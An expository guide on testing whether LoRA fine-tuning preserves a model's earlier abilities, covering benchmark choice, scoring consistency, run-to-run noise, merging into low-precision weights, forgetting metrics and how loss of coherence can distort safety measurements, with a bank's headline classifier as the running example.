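Few people set that limit in advance. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and in no case had the researchers stated beforehand how large a difference they would accept. Compression stores the weights at lower precision instead of training them, but a claim that an adapter leaves old abilities intact is also a claim of equivalence.

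### Listing what the model must keep

Suppose a bank has trained an adapter to label financial headlines. If the bank loads the adapter only for headlines, retention hardly matters. If staff also use the adapted model to answer questions, the bank needs a list such as this one, with invented limits:

| The model must still | Test | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions on length and format | IFEval | 2 points |
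| Answer staff questions about finance | Past questions with known answers | 2 points |
| Calculate interest and percentages | New word problems | 1 point |
| Answer in French | The same questions in French | 3 points |
| Refuse to help with fraud | Harmful requests, plus harmless ones of similar form | 1 point |

CapTrack's three groups (ability, default behaviour and carrying out instructions) are useful for finding gaps in the list.

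Each test should require the kind of answer users need. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) taught three small chat models new facts from engineering documents or biomedical articles, using several methods, including rank-16 LoRA. Averaged over the three models and two subjects, the LoRA models lost 24 points on IFEval, where the model writes a reply, but gained almost a point on MMLU, where the software compared the probabilities of the answer options. Their IFEval replies had shrunk to about a fifth of the original length, and a developer who ran only MMLU would have missed this change.

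### Fixing the prompt, the scoring and the decoding

A retention test should use the same questions, prompt template, length limit and scoring program for both models. In one of Singh's tests, changing only the rule for extracting answers raised a model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same replies.

Scoring a model with the same program before and after training can still give an unfair comparison, because training can change how accurately the program reads the model's answers. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained LoRA adapters to make models ignore misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. At first they read each answer from the probabilities of the first token. For Llama-3.1-8B, the result differed from the written answer on 6.9% of prompts before training and 19.7% after one type of training.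 Llama often began its answer with "(B", a single token that this shortcut didn't count. One apparent change in the model's behaviour was entirely due to this error. They then required the shortcut to match the written answer on at least 97% of test prompts.

Rounding can change a model's answers between runs even when it always chooses the most probable token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a rounded sum depends slightly on the order in which its terms are added, and that this order can depend on how many requests the hardware processes together.

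The share of results that change between reruns varies widely. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models with identical settings and found that between 1.2% and 2.3% of GSM8K outcomes flipped, with no systematic change in accuracy. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), up to 9.8% of GSM8K answers flipped between runs on a busy server, and accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that higher numerical precision greatly reduces differences between runs.

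The developer should run the starting model at least three times, with the same hardware, software and batch size as the fine-tuned model. A change in score after fine-tuning is meaningful only if it is larger than the spread between those runs.

### Testing the form that people will use

Merging an adapter should change the model only through rounding, but the rounding can matter. When Gupta and colleagues merged their adapters into weights stored in bf16, a common 16-bit format, the results of 48 of 51 trained models changed by more than a preset tolerance. Neighbouring bf16 values between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. A separate adapter can still apply such a small correction because the network computes the adapter's contribution separately.

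The damage is sometimes small. *BYOD* (2026) merged a high-rank LoRA adapter, and the average score on nine factual benchmarks fell by 0.4 points.

Merging into a 4-bit model is much riskier. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied formats in which each weight is a code times a scale shared by a block of weights. The positive codes are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Suppose the scale is 0.01 and a weight has code 2, so its value is 0.02. If the adapter adds 0.002, the exact code would be 2.2, which rounds back to 2, and the update disappears. Merging a LoRA adapter this way cut a Llama model's accuracy on bank customers' questions from 93.0% to 55.6%. Training the adapter with the rounding already in place kept the loss to at most 0.2 points.

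If merging erases the adapter's changes, the result is the starting model again, so its retention scores could look excellent. A developer who measured the target task with the adapter attached and retention after merging could report two good scores that no single model achieves. Both tests have to use the same files and serving software that users will get. Keeping the adapter separate avoids the problem but can slow text generation, which took 24% longer in one run by Li and colleagues.

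### Reading the lost answers

The developer should identify the questions that the starting model answered correctly and the fine-tuned model did not, even if the total score is unchanged. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145, the two models got different questions right.

Reading 30 or 40 of the lost answers next to the originals is often enough to identify a common fault. The reply may stop early, use the wrong format, contain only one word, or be well formed but wrong. Recovery tests are a good first step only for well-formed wrong answers, since a new prompt or a higher length limit may fix the others.

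In *InstructReplay*, the starting models gave 1,154 right answers over 1,620 attempts at BBH puzzles, and the LoRA models gave 1,041, a drop of 113. Over the same attempts, the number of replies from which the program could not extract an answer rose from 96 to 189. Those 93 extra failures could account for about four-fifths of the drop, though some of the replies may have been wrong anyway.

Reading the outputs by hand also helps check the benchmark. One IFEval prompt asks for a letter to a friend, all in lower case. After full fine-tuning, SmolLM3-3B replied with a single sentence that began with a capital. The score records the capitalization error, but a user would be more bothered that the model didn't write the letter.

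### An adapter for financial headlines

Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026) followed several of these steps in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*. They trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B to sort headlines into 35 event types, using 200,000 headlines labeled by the larger Qwen3-32B. They measured retention on MMLU-Pro, IFEval and GPQA and ran the frozen starting model three times.

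The best adapters, which were trained on the labels alone, raised the accuracy of the labels the model wrote from 77.3% to between 80.0% and 80.7%. When the software instead ranked all 35 labels by probability, accuracy rose from 52.6% to between 79.9% and 84.4%. A bank that uses the written label would therefore gain about three points, even though accuracy under ranking rose by about thirty.

The table gives retention scores, in percent and averaged over three training runs, for the five adapter configurations that Ashkboos and colleagues selected. The last column gives a rough 90% interval, in points, for the change in one score, calculated from the spread between runs.

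| Benchmark | Questions | Frozen model, three runs | Selected adapters | Interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | 62.2, 62.2, 62.3 | 62.5 to 62.8 | −0.1 to +0.6 |
| IFEval | 541 | 83.7, 85.6, 83.5 | 84.3 to 84.8 | −1.5 to +1.9 |
| GPQA | 198 | 48.0, 56.6, 53.5 | 53.0 to 54.5 | −5.5 to +7.9 |

MMLU-Pro could have detected a loss of less than one point, but GPQA could easily have missed a loss of five, since the frozen model's number of correct answers moved from 95 to 112 between runs. Singh calculates that confirming a change of less than 2 points takes about 749 GPQA questions, even at the flip rates typical of compressed models.

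The selection rule is a bigger problem because it biases the scores upward. Ashkboos and colleagues searched a grid of 432 training runs and kept a configuration only if it beat the frozen model on every test, including the three retention tests. A configuration that changed none of the three abilities would still beat the frozen model on all three retention tests about one time in eight, if each score were independently as likely to land above the frozen model's as below it. The selected adapters therefore can't show that this kind of training usually preserves old abilities.

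Other results in the paper avoid most of this bias. Ashkboos and colleagues also trained adapters on Qwen3-32B's written reasoning together with the labels, and report these runs whether or not they passed. For each of the five selected settings, they tried six ways of weighting the label against the reasoning. Three of the settings use 0.8 for the optimizer constant β₁, which gives 18 configurations. All 18 scored slightly above the frozen model on MMLU-Pro, but 17 scored below it on IFEval, and their IFEval average was 83.4%, compared with 84.3% for the frozen model.

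Ashkboos and colleagues treat the IFEval differences as ordinary variation, and they may be right. The frozen model's average depends heavily on one run at 85.6%, and the other two were close to the adapters' scores. But 17 of the 18 results point in the same direction, which could also mean a real loss of about a point. A few more runs of the frozen model would help settle this and would take very little compute.

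The tests also cover a narrow range of uses. Ashkboos and colleagues switched off the mode in which Qwen3-8B reasons at length before answering, and they used the same prompt template as in training. Their results don't show whether the adapted model still reasons well with that mode on, follows ordinary chat prompts, writes code or answers in French.

### Summarising several benchmarks

Suppose a developer has *K* benchmarks, and *d*ₖ is the score after training minus the score before it on benchmark *k*. Three common summaries are:

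- mean change = (1/*K*) Σ *d*ₖ
- mean decline, *F* = (1/*K*) Σ max(0, −*d*ₖ)
- largest decline, *W* = the largest value of max(0, −*d*ₖ)

Gains offset losses in the mean change but not in *F*, which counts every gain as zero. *W* depends only on the worst benchmark. Shi and colleagues use *F* as their main measure of forgetting, also report *W*, and check their conclusions with the mean change.

Three of their LoRA adapters show how much the choice matters. All figures are in points.

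| | Qwen3-4B, engineering | Qwen3-4B, biomedical | Phi-4-mini, engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −31.7 | −10.0 | −14.2 |
| MMLU | +4.2 | +3.9 | −1.1 |
| Mathematics | +5.0 | +2.0 | −22.0 |
| BBH | −1.1 | +10.7 | −3.3 |
| HumanEval+ | −25.0 | −42.2 | −12.5 |
| Mean change | −9.7 | −7.1 | −10.6 |
| Mean decline, *F* | 11.6 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Largest decline, *W* | 31.7 | 42.2 | 22.0 |

The Phi adapter is the worst of the three by mean change. The Qwen engineering adapter is the worst by *F*, because *F* ignores its gains. The Qwen biomedical adapter has the best mean change but is the worst by *W*, because it lost 42 points on HumanEval+, a coding test. A team that needs working code should reject it.

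*F* and *W* also make an unchanged model look damaged, because they include downward noise but not upward noise. If the difference between two runs of that model has a standard deviation of 3 points on each of five benchmarks, the mean change averages zero over many repetitions, but *F* averages about 1.2 points and *W* about 3.5. The developer should calculate both for reruns of the starting model before interpreting small values.

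A retention summary makes sense only alongside the gain on the target task. Across the six combinations of model and subject, *F* averaged 13.7 for LoRA and 28.1 for full fine-tuning. But LoRA learned only a third as many new facts, so it lost more per point gained. A developer choosing between adapters should first rule out any that breaks a limit on the list, then compare the averages of the rest.

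### When lost competence looks like lost safety

Safety tests usually assume that the model can still write a sensible reply. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that this assumption can fail after LoRA training. They trained four chat models with 1 to 8 billion weights on harmless tasks, then gave them 1,840 harmful requests. Another language model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether each reply was unsafe.

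After training on ARC science questions, which have one-letter answers, the share of replies that the judge marked unsafe rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for the most accurate version of Qwen-4B. This rise may overstate the loss of safety, because many of the replies to harmful requests were also single letters, and the judge marked many of these unsafe. In another case, a user claimed to have murdered a friend and asked how to destroy the evidence. The starting Llama-8B model refused at first but then gave tips. After training on true-or-false questions, it answered "FALSE", and the judge marked that unsafe too.

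The distortion can also make a model look safer. The same Qwen model's rate of unsafe replies fell to 5.2% after training on true-or-false questions, but a model that has mostly stopped writing sentences may be unable to help with anything, harmful or not. Gupta and colleagues found a similar problem with misleading hints. One of their Gemma adapters answered D on 54% of questions that had no hint. A model biased toward D will often give that answer even when a hint points to another letter, so it seems to resist being misled.

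Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the replies, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability. This flags incoherent replies, though a developer should also read some replies. The harmless requests in the bank's list serve the same purpose. If the model answers "How do I get a stain out of a shirt?" with a single letter, its single-letter reply to a harmful request doesn't show whether it is willing to help. The report should then count refusals, harmful help and unusable replies separately.

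The choice of test can change the result even when the replies are coherent. After training on math word problems, Llama-8B produced fewer unsafe replies than before on one set of harmful requests and more on another. A developer who tried both sets should report both results.

### Deciding what to do

The bank can now compare each result with the limit it set. A gain is no reason to reject an adapter, so only the lower side of the limit matters. With a limit of 2 points, the decision depends on the 90% interval for the change:

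| Interval | Reading | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −1.3 to +0.5 | Any loss is probably under 2 points | Accept |
| −6.5 to −3.5 | The loss is probably over 2 points | Retrain with a smaller step or keep the adapter separate |
| −4.8 to +1.8 | The data fit both | Undetermined |

The interval should reflect both the choice of questions and the variation between runs. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) applies a similar rule to models after supervised fine-tuning, with a limit of 2 points in either direction. It averages five evaluation runs for each question before comparing the models.

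The bank should accept the adapter only if every item on the list passes in the form that people will use. But if each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of passing a model that has lost nothing, that model will pass all ten only 11% of the time. The bank should therefore keep the list short or use more questions per item than a single test would need.

If a loss is clearly too large and hand reading shows that it isn't a fault in the test, the bank can retrain with a smaller step, meaning a lower learning rate or a smaller scale on the LoRA update. Four of the five configurations that passed in the headline study used a learning rate of 0.00005, and four had α at 8, which multiplies a rank-32 update by only 0.25. The bank can also add general instructions, paired with the starting model's own answers, to the training data. This cut the average *F* from 28.1 to 2.4 in *InstructReplay*,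 although those runs trained all the weights. After trying several settings, the bank should test the chosen one on questions that played no part in the choice.

**Keeping the adapter separate** makes sense if a smaller step loses too much performance on the target task, or if merging makes the result worse. The starting model can then handle everything except headlines. This works only if the software can reliably tell headlines from other requests, so the final test has to include the software's choice of when to use the adapter.

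**The result is undetermined** if the interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable losses. More questions will narrow the interval, and so will more runs if most of the spread comes from noise. With a loss limit of 2 points, the GPQA result in the headline study is undetermined, even though every selected adapter scored above the frozen model.
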